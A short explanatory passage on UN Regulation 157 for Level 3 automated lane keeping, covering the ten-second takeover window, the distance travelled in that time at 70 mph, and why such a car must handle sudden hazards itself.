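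UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a routine request to take over before the car starts to stop itself. At 70 mph, the car travels more than 300 metres in that time. It can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a lorry that sheds its load 80 metres ahead. A Level 3 car therefore has to deal with sudden emergencies itself and keep driving safely until the driver is ready. A car that could always do that, and stop safely if nobody took over, would be close to Level 4.
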